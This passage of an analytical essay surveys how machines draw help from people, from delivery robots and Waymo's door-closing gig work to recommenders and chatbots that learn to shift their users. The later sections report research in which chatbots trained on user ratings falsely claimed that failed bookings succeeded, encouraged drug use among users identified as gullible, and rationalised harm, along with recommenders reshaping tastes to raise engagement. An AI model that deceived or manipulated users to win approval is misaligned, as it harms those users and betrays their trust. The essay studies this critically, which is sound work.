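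Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether they would like to have the robot at home. Seven said they could imagine it and 24 said they couldn't. Most people's reason was that they had not seen it do anything they needed at home, and only two mentioned the faults. This bears on claim (b), that being served explains why a machine persists. The participants had repeatedly got the robot working again, but most would not have kept it. Help during a forty-minute session can't keep a machine in use for years if nobody wants what it does.

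### Requests from a stranger's robot

A passer-by doesn't need a robot that is delivering someone else's parcel, so the first of the three reasons doesn't apply. People have freed stuck delivery robots on real streets, but an experiment can change the request while keeping the robot's difficulty the same. Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, did this in virtual reality with 24 people. Each participant met a delivery robot in three situations: when the participant was blocking its way, when it couldn't press the button at a traffic light, and when it was stuck and needed a push.

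Each participant went through all three situations three times, with a different kind of request each time:

- The robot spoke, giving an instruction and a reason, such as "Please let me pass" and "I am going to be late".
- The robot displayed a sad face.
- The robot projected a game onto the street. When it was stuck, for example, it projected the hero of *Pac-Man* in front of it and ghosts to chase in the direction it needed to go.

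People helped in 209 of the 216 encounters. They helped 70 times out of 72 when the robot spoke, 69 when it looked sad and 70 when it offered a game. The two people who refused a spoken request didn't want the effort of pushing. In the other five cases, people hadn't fully understood what the robot needed.

Almost everyone helped, so their behaviour is almost no evidence of the effect of each request. Pushing a virtual robot also takes very little effort, and helping didn't keep participants from anything urgent. The researchers tried to limit any sense of obligation by not mentioning beforehand that the robot would seek help, and by telling people only to respond spontaneously to any cues from it. But someone who has agreed to take part in a study, and has nothing else to do in it, may take even that as an instruction to cooperate.

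The ratings are more informative, because any pressure people felt from the experimenter was roughly the same for all three requests. People said they were most willing to help when the robot offered a game and least willing when it spoke. The sad face was in between, and was reliably more effective than speech only when the robot was stuck, which demanded the most effort from them. This is evidence that apparent distress can make people modestly more willing to help. Yu and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a collaborative game, in which people were more inclined to help robots that looked sad.

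In interviews, nine people said that the sad face made them feel empathy. One helped for a different reason, saying "I don't want to see that sad face". People who pull the battery out of a chirping alarm have a similar motive. In both cases the signal works because it is unpleasant, and people do whatever ends it soonest. Nine people could tell that the robot needed help but not what kind. Two misread the face, one as a low battery and the other as a malfunction.

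Speech was the clearest form of request and the least polite. Eight people heard it as a command, and seven said they felt obliged to help. One worried that the robot might hurt them for not complying. So a machine that gives instructions can produce obedience, just as an experimenter can. The Lego study mixed these two sources of authority when the experimenter told the reluctant pair to do what the robot said.

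The games worked through curiosity rather than need, obedience or pity. Some people wanted to see whether they could solve the puzzle, and two said the game distracted them from the effort of pushing. Four people said they would help such a robot again, while another four said they might stop responding to spoken requests if they heard them often in daily life. They made these predictions about their own behaviour after an hour in a laboratory, so testing them would take a longer study.

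### Ignoring a person in a box

Reluctance was easier to see in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch, 2024), in which 17 researchers, designers and students in fields related to urban robots acted out the same three situations. They took turns playing the robot, sitting inside a cardboard box on wheels with one-way film on the sides to hide them and a pole to point with. Their written instructions were to get help from a pedestrian without using language. The pedestrian's instructions mentioned only an errand, such as buying groceries, and asked for a natural reaction.

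In this design, the pedestrians didn't need the robot, had something else to do, and hadn't been told to expect a request from it. More difficulties arose under these conditions. Ten participants assumed that a service robot could manage by itself, so some of them didn't recognise the request. Ten also felt no responsibility for it. "Why should I spend my time helping something that is making a profit?" one of them asked. Seven thought that helping was a job for someone with more expertise, and six worried about safety. When some of the "robots" chased pedestrians who were walking away, or rubbed against them, the pedestrians kept their distance or fled.

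Five people playing the robot showed anxiety by shaking the pole or twisting the box, and three pedestrians who had not helped at first then paid closer attention and stepped in. Each pedestrian's behavior changed within a single encounter, so differences between people can't explain the change. But violent shaking is also noisier and lasts longer than gentle shaking, and the pedestrians may have needed more time to work out what was going on. One participant found sadness in a robot manipulative and compared it to emotional blackmail.

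Four participants became more sympathetic to the robot once they learned that someone else, not a fault in the robot, had caused the obstacle. People may therefore help a machine less when its breakdown looks like its own failure than when it looks like bad luck.

Regular movements made it easier for people to see that the robot needed something, although in the earlier finding on gadgets it was unpredictability that made people readier to see a mind. Eight participants said that repetitive, machine-like movements helped them understand that the robot was trying to communicate, whereas movements without a pattern could look erratic or broken. Four were reminded of robot vacuum cleaners that get stuck and keep driving back and forth. A real vacuum cleaner makes those movements because it is stuck, and its owner learns what they mean. A machine could therefore signal a need clearly without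 anyone designing the signal, though the role-play can't show how often that happens.

The study is limited as evidence about robots. It has few participants, all of them specialists, and no comparison group that met a silent box. It counts the people who mentioned a motive in discussion but doesn't measure how often that motive led to help. The box also contained a person who really did want help.

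A better design would let a robot break down after the task was over, when the participants believed the study had ended and the experimenter had gone. Half of the robots would plead and half would just stop. If people helped the silent robots as often as the pleading ones, the plea would have made no difference. If nobody helped either kind, helping in studies like the one with Lego probably came from the task or the experimenter. Adding a group that still needed the robot for the task would distinguish those two explanations.

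### Who wrote the plea

In each study of helping, a person intended the request to work. Bajones and colleagues wrote the messages about being lost and stuck, just as the inventors of the smoke alarm designed its chirp. In the virtual street, designers chose the sad face because earlier research had found that it made bystanders more helpful. In the role-play, the people in the box had instructions to get help. These studies support claim (a), that a machine's condition can lead people to serve it, at least when a message or gesture explains what it needs. They don't show that the machine aims to be served.

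Accidents in the Lego study came closest to an unscripted case. Participants sometimes pressed the robot's bumper by mistake, which briefly locked its brakes. When unplanned faults like this occurred, people tried the remedies that the robot had given them for earlier faults. The unplanned faults prompted people to help, even though no one had intended them to. But the participants had learned the remedies from scripted messages, and they still had models to finish.

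Bajones and colleagues also planned a robot that would seek help without an operator. It would first ask whoever had given the last command, if that was recent, and otherwise the nearest person. If that person didn't react or couldn't solve the problem, the robot would drop them from its list and try the next, until the fault was gone or the list was empty. Judged by its behaviour, the robot would have the goal of getting unstuck with someone's help, because it would keep trying different people and stop once one of them succeeded. The Kenton test would assign this goal to the robot together with its designers, because if a push no longer freed the robot, it would still ask people in the same order, and the engineers, not the robot, would notice and rewrite the program.

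## Machines that stop in public and the people who get them moving

When a driverless taxi or delivery robot gets stuck on a street, the people nearby have not agreed to take part in a study. Most are on their way somewhere, few need the machine, and they can walk past without disappointing an experimenter. Watching them is therefore a better guide than an experiment to what a stalled machine can make passersby do.

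### An open door in Los Angeles

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, will not move while any door is even slightly open. Dnistran (2025), in *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It’s Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors*, explains that this is for safety, and that the Jaguar I-Pace, then used for all of Waymo's public rides, has ordinary doors that a person has to close. If a passenger leaves one open, the car stays where it is.

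Don Adkins came across one of these cars on the Sunset Strip late one night in December 2025. According to Bonos, in *When robot taxis get stuck, a secret army of humans*, Adkins heard a synthetic voice from the car say "Please close the right-side rear door, thanks." The door looked closed to Adkins, and he was going to ignore the request. Then a driver stuck behind the car started honking, so Adkins stepped into the street and pushed the door shut, and the car drove away.

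Waymo presumably wanted the voice to get a passer-by to act, but the voice alone didn't persuade Adkins. He changed his mind when a driver who just wanted to get past honked. A stranded car can get help through the trouble it causes other people, though probably nobody designed it to. This is one man's recollection, and nobody counted the people who may have heard the same request and kept walking.

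Waymo also pays people to close its cars' doors. In Los Angeles it uses Honk, an app that offers jobs to towing companies. Evangelica Cuevas, who owns one of them, told Bonos that she gets about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. She said her workers don't always get the car's precise location and can spend ten minutes to an hour looking for it, partly on foot because some streets are too narrow for the truck. Waymo replied that a backup GPS source keeps its cars trackable. Another tow operator, Cesar Marenco, does up to three Waymo jobs a week and once freed a car by removing a seat belt caught in its door.

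Some operators refuse. When a power cut in San Francisco that December knocked out the traffic lights, many Waymo cars blocked the road while they waited for remote workers to confirm that they could proceed. Jesus Ajuiñiga, who manages a towing company there, turned down Waymo's requests because the fee was less than the $250 he normally charges for such a tow. He also worried about having to pay for any damage to a car's sensors. Nobody in the laboratory studies stood to lose money by helping, so a refusal like his couldn't have occurred in them.

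By February 2026 Waymo was trying a different workforce in Atlanta, drivers for the food-delivery app DoorDash. One driver posted a screenshot of an offer to close a Waymo door. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, reports that it paid $6.25 for accepting the job and another $5 for completing it. The driver had to send proof to get the extra $5, according to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open*. The two companies confirmed a pilot in which the app notifies drivers near a stranded car. They declined to say whether Waymo was paying, according to The Star's *Waymo tries finding DoorDash drivers to shut open robotaxi doors* (2026), though several headlines presented it as fact.

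Public employees do some of the work too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), company protocols often require a remote assistant to call 911 if they can't wake a sleeping passenger through the car's speakers. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of calls like these end with someone going to hospital.

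| What happens | Who needs something | Who decides | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car halts with a door ajar | The car needs a closed door, and Waymo needs the car back in service | Waymo, which set the rule | Waymo, and the drivers stuck behind |
| A voice asks a passer-by to close it | Waymo, and by now the drivers behind as well | The passer-by | The passer-by, who steps into the street unpaid |
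| An app offers the job | Waymo needs a worker, and the worker needs income | The worker, at a price set by others | In Los Angeles, Waymo pays the fee and the towing company pays for fuel and search time |
| A passenger doesn't wake up | Occasionally the passenger, who may be ill | The remote assistant, under company protocol | The city |

The sequence starts because the car needs its door closed, but people make every decision after that, and the person who does the work often isn't the one who benefits.

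### Sidewalk robots and the people who walk past them

Delivery robots get stuck for more ordinary reasons, such as snow. Yu and colleagues based the three situations in their virtual street on 177 TikTok videos of people meeting such robots. They also cite street observations by Anna Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, who saw passers-by clear snow in front of robots or nudge them back onto their path. In another study, a window cleaner stopped work to let delivery robots through. These cases show that strangers help without pay and without an experimenter watching, but not how often. People are probably more likely to post a video of somebody rescuing a robot than one of people walking past it.

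Dobrosovestnova and Tim Reinboth considered such help in *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care*. A push can be seen as unpaid and mostly invisible work for the company that owns the robot, or as an act of care toward something that seems to be struggling. They treat this as a real ambiguity, and it doesn't have to be resolved, since someone may push a robot purely out of sympathy and still save its owner the cost of sending an employee.

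For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a white box on wheels, about the size of a delivery robot, and put an "on delivery" sign on it. They had it stop in front of a puddle with leaves in it on a university campus in Sydney. When it stopped, a pair of binocular-like lenses flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle with the doubtful area coloured in, a description of the problem and a request for help. The researchers hid the request because they wanted people to help out of curiosity, not because a robot had told them to.

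In 15.5 hours, the researchers recorded 29 instances of help. Most helpers told the robot something like "Yes, it's safe to go", while four cleared the path and two pushed it. Estimates of foot traffic imply that roughly 13,200 people walked by, or about 455 for each instance of help. That ratio somewhat understates people's willingness to help, since the robot was unavailable during interviews and while the team reset the scene. Even so, people helped far less often than on the virtual street, where almost everyone did.

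On the main pedestrian path, the robot got help about once for every 930 people, compared with once for every 205 at the two quieter sites. But the main path was so much busier that help came about equally often everywhere, a little less than twice an hour. A stuck robot needs only one helpful person before its battery runs out, so claim (a), that a machine's state causes people to serve it, is much easier to satisfy than a low rate of helping would suggest.

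The researchers tried to attract more attention with a flagpole that waved and nodded, and later with a two-note beep. The beep made more people glance at the robot, but neither led to significantly more help. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and left, nine hadn't realised that it needed anything. Another nine had realised but walked on, mostly because the robot was somebody else's property or because they thought it needed an expert. One said it would be "rude to touch it". The low rate of help is therefore partly due to the robot not making its request clear. In an earlier study that Yu and colleagues cite, a robot asked people for directions aloud, and someone gave them in 36 of about 100 encounters.

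Two researchers operated the robot throughout. One drove it and moved the flag, and the other listened to what people said and chose the replies on its screen. The study is therefore evidence about how pedestrians behave, not about what a robot would do by itself. Four of the helpers said they had helped partly because they thought it would train the robot's software. If they had been right, their help would have changed how the robot behaved later, which is the sort of link that claim (b) requires. But the robot learned nothing, and it drove on because a researcher was controlling it with a gamepad.

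### Furniture moved for a vacuum cleaner

People also adapt their homes to robots that get stuck in them. For *"My Roomba Is Rambo"* (2007), Ja-Young Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Owners moved furniture and tidied away cables so the robot could get around, and some gave it a name. Most of them were enthusiasts, who probably take more trouble than other people. For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Julia Fink and colleagues followed nine households with a new Roomba for six months and found that not all of them kept using it.

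Here the person who moves the sofa also gets the clean floor, so there is less reason to ask who is exploiting whom. Closing a car door solves the problem only until another careless passenger leaves it open, but raising a sofa prevents the robot from ever getting stuck there again. The robot's breakdowns, if they affect its future at all, make later breakdowns rarer.

Rearranging the furniture might still help to explain why some robots stay in use. An owner may put away a Roomba that jams under the same cupboard every morning, but keep using one that runs freely in an adapted home. That would satisfy the part of (b) about persistence, though owners presumably move the furniture because they want the cleaning. The effect would be hard to confirm by observation. Households that rearranged their rooms might well keep their robots longer, but people who like a robot are more likely to do both.

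### Latour's door-closer

Long before robotaxis, the French sociologist Bruno Latour wrote about a door-closer that had stopped working. His essay *Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together* (1988), published under the name Jim Johnson, starts with a handwritten notice on a door in freezing weather, saying that the door-closer was on strike and begging people to keep the door closed.

Latour asks what work the door-closer had been doing. A wall keeps out the cold but also keeps people in. A hinged door lets people through, but it keeps out the cold only if everyone remembers to shut it, which they don't. The owner of the building can try to train every visitor, hire a porter, or install a mechanism. Latour calls handing over work in this way *delegation*. Visitors then have to adapt to the mechanism. A plain spring slams the door on people who are too slow. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it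 takes its energy from whoever pushes the door open, so small children and frail old people find the door harder to use. When the mechanism fails, visitors have to shut the door themselves again, and somebody has to write a notice telling them so.

Waymo has tried nearly the same list of solutions. Its spokeswoman told Bonos that the company focuses on "educating and informing our riders", which amounts to trying to train every visitor. The tow operators and delivery drivers serve as porters, hired for one door at a time, and the voice that Adkins heard serves as the notice. Taxi drivers used to close doors routinely. Philip Koopman, a retired engineering professor who studied autonomous vehicles for nearly 30 years, described this to Bonos as part of being "the captain of the ship". Waymo delegated the driving to software, but not the task of closing the doors.

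Latour concludes that action in general is shared between people and things. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999) he goes further and argues that purposeful action belongs to the arrangements that combine humans and objects, not to either on their own. This is quite a good account of how the Jaguar's door got closed. The door sensor, the recorded voice, the blocked lane, the honking driver and Adkins all contributed, and leaving out any of them would make the result harder to explain.

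Latour's argument is less helpful about intention. The notice is funny because a door-closer can't go on strike. It has no demands that anyone could meet to get it back to work. Ajuiñiga's refusal was much closer to a strike, because he had a price in mind and would presumably have sent a truck if Waymo had met it. Latour could fairly answer that he never said door-closers have minds, and that he only wanted sociologists to stop overlooking the things that do part of society's work. But the claim that action is shared leaves open which participants intended anything, and in this case that isn't hard to find out.

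### Whose labour?

*Heteromation* (2017), by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, describes computer systems that leave essential tasks to people who get little or nothing for doing them, while a company gets the value. On this more political reading, it is misleading to say that the car needs help, because it is Waymo that needs a worker. Waymo chose cars with manual doors, made the rule that they must not move with a door open, and uses an app to find someone who will close the door for about $20. On this view, the company steers people through design and pay, and talking about what machines need hides the people whose labour keeps them going.

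For robotaxis, most of this is right. A company decision is behind nearly every step, and the costs fall on people who have little say in them. Cuevas said the fees don't always cover her fuel and labour. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the Los Angeles Times that a company loses "a lot of incentives to do something" when someone else takes on the responsibility, and that local governments are heavily subsidising automated driving. Yu and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own robot, warning that showing a robot's weaknesses could burden the public with free labour and that their efforts to attract more helpers risked becoming manipulative.

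But the objection doesn't cover everything. Waymo intended the voice but probably not the honking, so not all of the steering on the Sunset Strip was planned. Some helpers also don't feel used. Nine people in the peephole study enjoyed being needed, and one felt "powerful". Their enjoyment means that low pay and company design can't fully explain why people help, though it doesn't settle whether a company should pay for the help. And saying that a car needs a closed door doesn't hide anyone's labour if we also ask who wants the car to move.

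### Doors that close themselves

Waymo and DoorDash said in their joint statement about the Atlanta pilot that Waymo's future vehicles would have automated door closures. More than a year before newspapers reported the door-closing jobs, Waymo (2024) announced that the Hyundai Ioniq 5s it was ordering would come with "power doors". If Waymo's cars kept getting stranded because of the help this brought, the company would have a reason to leave the doors as they were instead of changing them.

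The replacement has since started to arrive. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) describes the Ojai, an electric van that Waymo developed with the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Bonos had reported that the van's sliding doors can open and close automatically, though Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) mentions only "elevator-like doors". Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026) reports that Waymo opened the vans to all its riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco in August 2026. ABC Color's *Waymo estrena en EE.UU. sus nuevos robotaxis Ojai, fabricados en China* (2026) put their number at about 300. Earlier in the year, Min's *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* had counted more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles in those cities, so the Jaguars probably still make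 up most of the fleet. FOX 11's *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles* confirms that the Jaguars remain in service at the same fares. Robotaxi operators were still paying gig workers to close doors in July.

So the help doesn't explain why the fault exists. A smoke alarm's makers keep the chirp because of what people do when they hear it, whereas Waymo is paying to get rid of a failure that costs it money. Koopman thought the company would have to reduce such incidents to compete with Uber and Lyft.

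Help could still make the fault last longer, because a company can put up with a fault for longer when help is cheaper. Suppose that an open door strands each Jaguar once a month, that getting it closed costs $24, and that fitting motors to the car's doors would cost $2,000. Of these figures, only the $24 is real. The fees come to $288 a year, so the company would recover the cost of the motors in about seven years. If passers-by closed half the doors for free, it would take about fourteen years. If every rescue cost the $250 that Ajuiñiga charges for a tow, it would take eight months. Lost fares and annoyed riders would shorten all three periods.

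This is Smith's point about incentives, a weak form of claim (b). The help would partly explain why cars with manual doors are still on the road, even though nobody keeps the doors manual in order to be helped. Whether this is true of Waymo depends on how often its doors stay open and how much it would cost to refit the cars. The company's spokeswoman told Bonos only that door problems are "not too common".

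## Recommenders and chatbots that learn to influence their users

A Waymo car with an open door stops in the same way whether or not anyone comes to close it, but a recommender system changes what it shows people based on what they clicked before. A chatbot trained on users' ratings also changes in response to its users. Such systems can learn to change their users even though nobody specified that aim. They are also a better test of claim (b) than printers or cars, because researchers can change the score the systems are trained to maximize and train them again.

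### The feedback loop

A recommender repeatedly shows people items, records what they click, watch or skip, and updates to make items like the ones they clicked or watched more likely to appear. By the next round, some of those people have changed, partly because of what the recommender showed them.

Like the torpedo, a recommender corrects itself from the results of its last move, but it can also change the users whose behavior it predicts, whereas the torpedo's turns didn't alter the ship's course. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. They regard the second as a form of cheating, since the system has changed the task instead of solving it. This can happen without changing anyone's mind. For example,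 a news site full of inflammatory articles may end up with a more extreme readership just because moderate readers leave.

Whether a recommender can raise its score by changing people depends partly on how long a period the score covers. Suppose a recommender can offer either a mix of items or only one kind. People prefer the mix at first, but after five days (an invented figure) of seeing only one kind, their tastes shift toward it.

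| | Clicks a day, days 1–5 | Clicks a day, days 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Narrow diet | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 |

A learner scored by the day compares 0.5 clicks for the mixture with 0.4 for the narrow diet and picks the mixture, so it never collects data on what the narrow diet would do by day six. A learner scored on the ten-day total tries both on enough people and settles on the narrow diet. Neither requires a concept of taste, and the second requires only a record that one way of choosing items ended with six clicks and the other with five. The narrow diet's total doesn't pass the mixture's until the seventh day, so a learner scored over five days would still pick the mixture.

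Daily scoring protects people only partly. It gives the daily learner no incentive to create narrow tastes, but if some users already have them, the learner will find that the narrow diet gets 0.8 clicks from those users and will keep serving it.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour, in this technical sense, if that behaviour would raise the score used in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, stress that a system may still fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity. They also explain that the period the score covers matters, because a capable recommender might get someone addicted over many steps but none could do so in a single step.

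### Simulated users whose tastes can shift

Krueger's team first tested whether a learner scored only on the present would ignore the future. In one test, a program chose in each round whether to give up half a point to receive a full point in the next round. Its training counted only the current round, so it should have kept the half point every time, and programs with ordinary training nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran many programs side by side. It periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varied the settings. With large populations, the programs often started to give up the half point. Their own training didn't reward this, but programs that happened to do it scored better over several rounds, so the outer layer copied them.

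This is selection, as with the begging chicks, and it can happen with ordinary software. A company that runs two versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one that gets more clicks is adding something like an outer layer, even if each version learns only from the current day.

Short-sighted training also failed without an outer layer. In three out of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, programs went on giving up the half point 80 to 90% of the time. A program that gave up the half point in the last round is likely to do so again in this one. It therefore tends to receive the full point from its earlier choice just as it gives up another half point, and Q-learning wrongly attributes the full point to the new choice.

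Krueger and colleagues also removed the future reward by moving each program to a different copy of the game after every round. When a program gave up reward in one round, another program received the later benefit. In most cases, the programs went back to giving up reward about as often as they did under ordinary training. This is in effect the test that Kenton and colleagues later proposed for goals. The programs acted differently once giving up reward brought them nothing, so the later reward explains why they had done it.

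Next the researchers simulated a news site. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to use the site. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer layer and 20 without. With it, the learner made accurate predictions sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The readership also changed faster, typically until only one type of reader was left. When learners with and without the outer layer were equally accurate, interests drifted more with it only if the learners were right more than 60% of the time, and drifted less if they were weaker.

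Moving learners between copies of the site did not work well, so the evidence that readers drifted *because* drift was rewarded is weaker here than in the game. Krueger and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the drift into their simulated readers. They found that changing the training method can increase the drift while the score stays the same.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a later simulation that was closer to the clicks example, because it compared learners with different time spans. Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and drifted toward tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from people who ended up there. One learner maximised engagement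 at each step, and another maximised it over the long run. A third also maximised a long-run score, but that score included how well its choices fitted users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Step-by-step learner | Long-run learner | Long-run learner with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
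| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run learner got 31% more engagement than the step-by-step one, but the items users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their original tastes. The step-by-step learner pushed users the same way, though less far. Adding the extra terms largely solved the problem but reduced the long-run learner's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though it might matter more to a company that depends on advertising.

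The researchers accept that original tastes are a crude standard, since someone who gradually learned to like jazz would count as harmed. They also chose a set-up in which a long-run learner would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. The size of the gap therefore can't be used to estimate the effect on any actual platform. But the comparison does show that the period over which a learner is scored can by itself determine how far it shifts users' tastes, even when the simulated users and the kind of items stay the same.

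### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot needed much less foresight to become harmful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds of training, it was behaving harmfully in all four kinds of conversation they tried.

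In one kind of conversation, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior, such as drug use or violence, because users wanted that support and approved when they got it.

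Most people in therapy would presumably not reward that, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users who did. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else suitable advice. Treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other, so a chatbot scores highest if it can tell them apart. It did this using background information about each user, even when that information didn't describe anyone as gullible.

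The therapy conversations were only one reply long, so the chatbot could not increase its reward by changing anybody, and just learned which answer each kind of person would reward. In another set of conversations, it could earn higher ratings by changing what people did. Users who were unsure about, say, trying cigarettes had a good experience if they went ahead, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this arrangement is unrealistic. When they trained over as many as ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. This experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that long-run scoring is dangerous, although the danger was clear in the simulated recommenders.

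Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little for the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking instead. This resembles the plasticity that Nagel took as a sign of a goal, though the chatbot acquired the new way of getting a good rating through training rather than working it out during a conversation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models.

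Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained chatbots write out private reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and in rare cases it stated a harmful motive. The researchers decline to treat these apparent signs of intention as evidence of it, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. They call this pattern motivated reasoning caused by the training.

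### What people reward in real conversations

The experiment assumed that some people approve of replies that harm them, and real users do sometimes approve of replies that could. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, or in which people let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

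Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The share fell below the baseline where there were signs that people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it immediately, and one wrote "it wasn't me". But people who adopted conspiracy theories with the chatbot's encouragement mostly continued to believe them, so regret would not have lowered their ratings.

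This supports the assumption behind the 2024 experiment, but not all of its result. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for harm in conversations with vulnerable users. The chatbot could have learned to treat such people differently, but people in a crisis may also just ask for more direction. The study also didn't track how any rating was used in training. The share of worrying conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users did, or different people started leaving feedback.

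AI companies often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model on made-up conversations and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Training on those scores would sometimes reward a chatbot for disempowering people. The closest public example of a chatbot learning from the users it influences is probably the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, since OpenAI said users' ratings may have contributed to the problem.

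### What happens when researchers change a real feed

For social media, the field evidence fits the simulations less well. It is also harder to collect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that outsiders usually need a platform's permission to study its effects, and companies rarely give it. Meta did cooperate with researchers on a series of Facebook and Instagram experiments in which some users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, others saw no reshared posts, and others saw a chronological feed. None of these changes detectably affected how polarised people were. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that reducing like-minded sources had not brought the predicted fall in extreme attitudes.

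In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They used a browser extension, which can rearrange a feed without the platform's help, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities like compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

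Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. That would undo roughly two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. The study had ten main outcomes, so one result significant at the usual 5% level could be due to chance. But all five alternatives moved the index in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a fall of 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't alter what other people chose to post.

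They also recorded how long people stayed. If a platform's ranking were already the best possible at holding people's attention, any change to it should reduce the time they spend there. Time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's ranking was apparently not even the best available at keeping desktop users on the site, so it is risky to assume that a deployed recommender has learned every way of raising its score, including changing its users.

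In the simulations, learning systems change their simulated users a great deal, while real feeds seem to change political attitudes slightly or not at all. Part of the difference arises because a simulated user has no family, job or television, and changes only in response to the recommender. The two kinds of study also measure different things. Someone's viewing could narrow to a single subject without changing how they feel about the opposing political party.

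The field experiments also changed the posts people saw, but not how the platforms trained their software. They can show how much a feed affects people, which is claim (a), but not whether the software produces that feed because of its effect on people. Some controlled experiments come closer to showing this. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports one in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made the audience more polarised and led it to more extreme items, as a mathematical model had predicted. A platform could test its own system directly by training one version on daily clicks and another on monthly clicks, assigning users to them at random, and comparing how much the users' tastes changed. None of these field studies did that, so whether deployed recommenders act on an incentive to change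 tastes remains open.

### Whose goal is it?

A recommender changes its users and their clicks change the recommender, so it isn't obvious where the system with the goal begins and ends. Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, treat the recommender and its users as one system. They call it a *social machine*, an arrangement in which people and devices each do part of a task and communicate through a fixed interface. Examples include an assembly line and YouTube's recommender together with its viewers. The viewers only want to be entertained, but each click also affects what later viewers will see.

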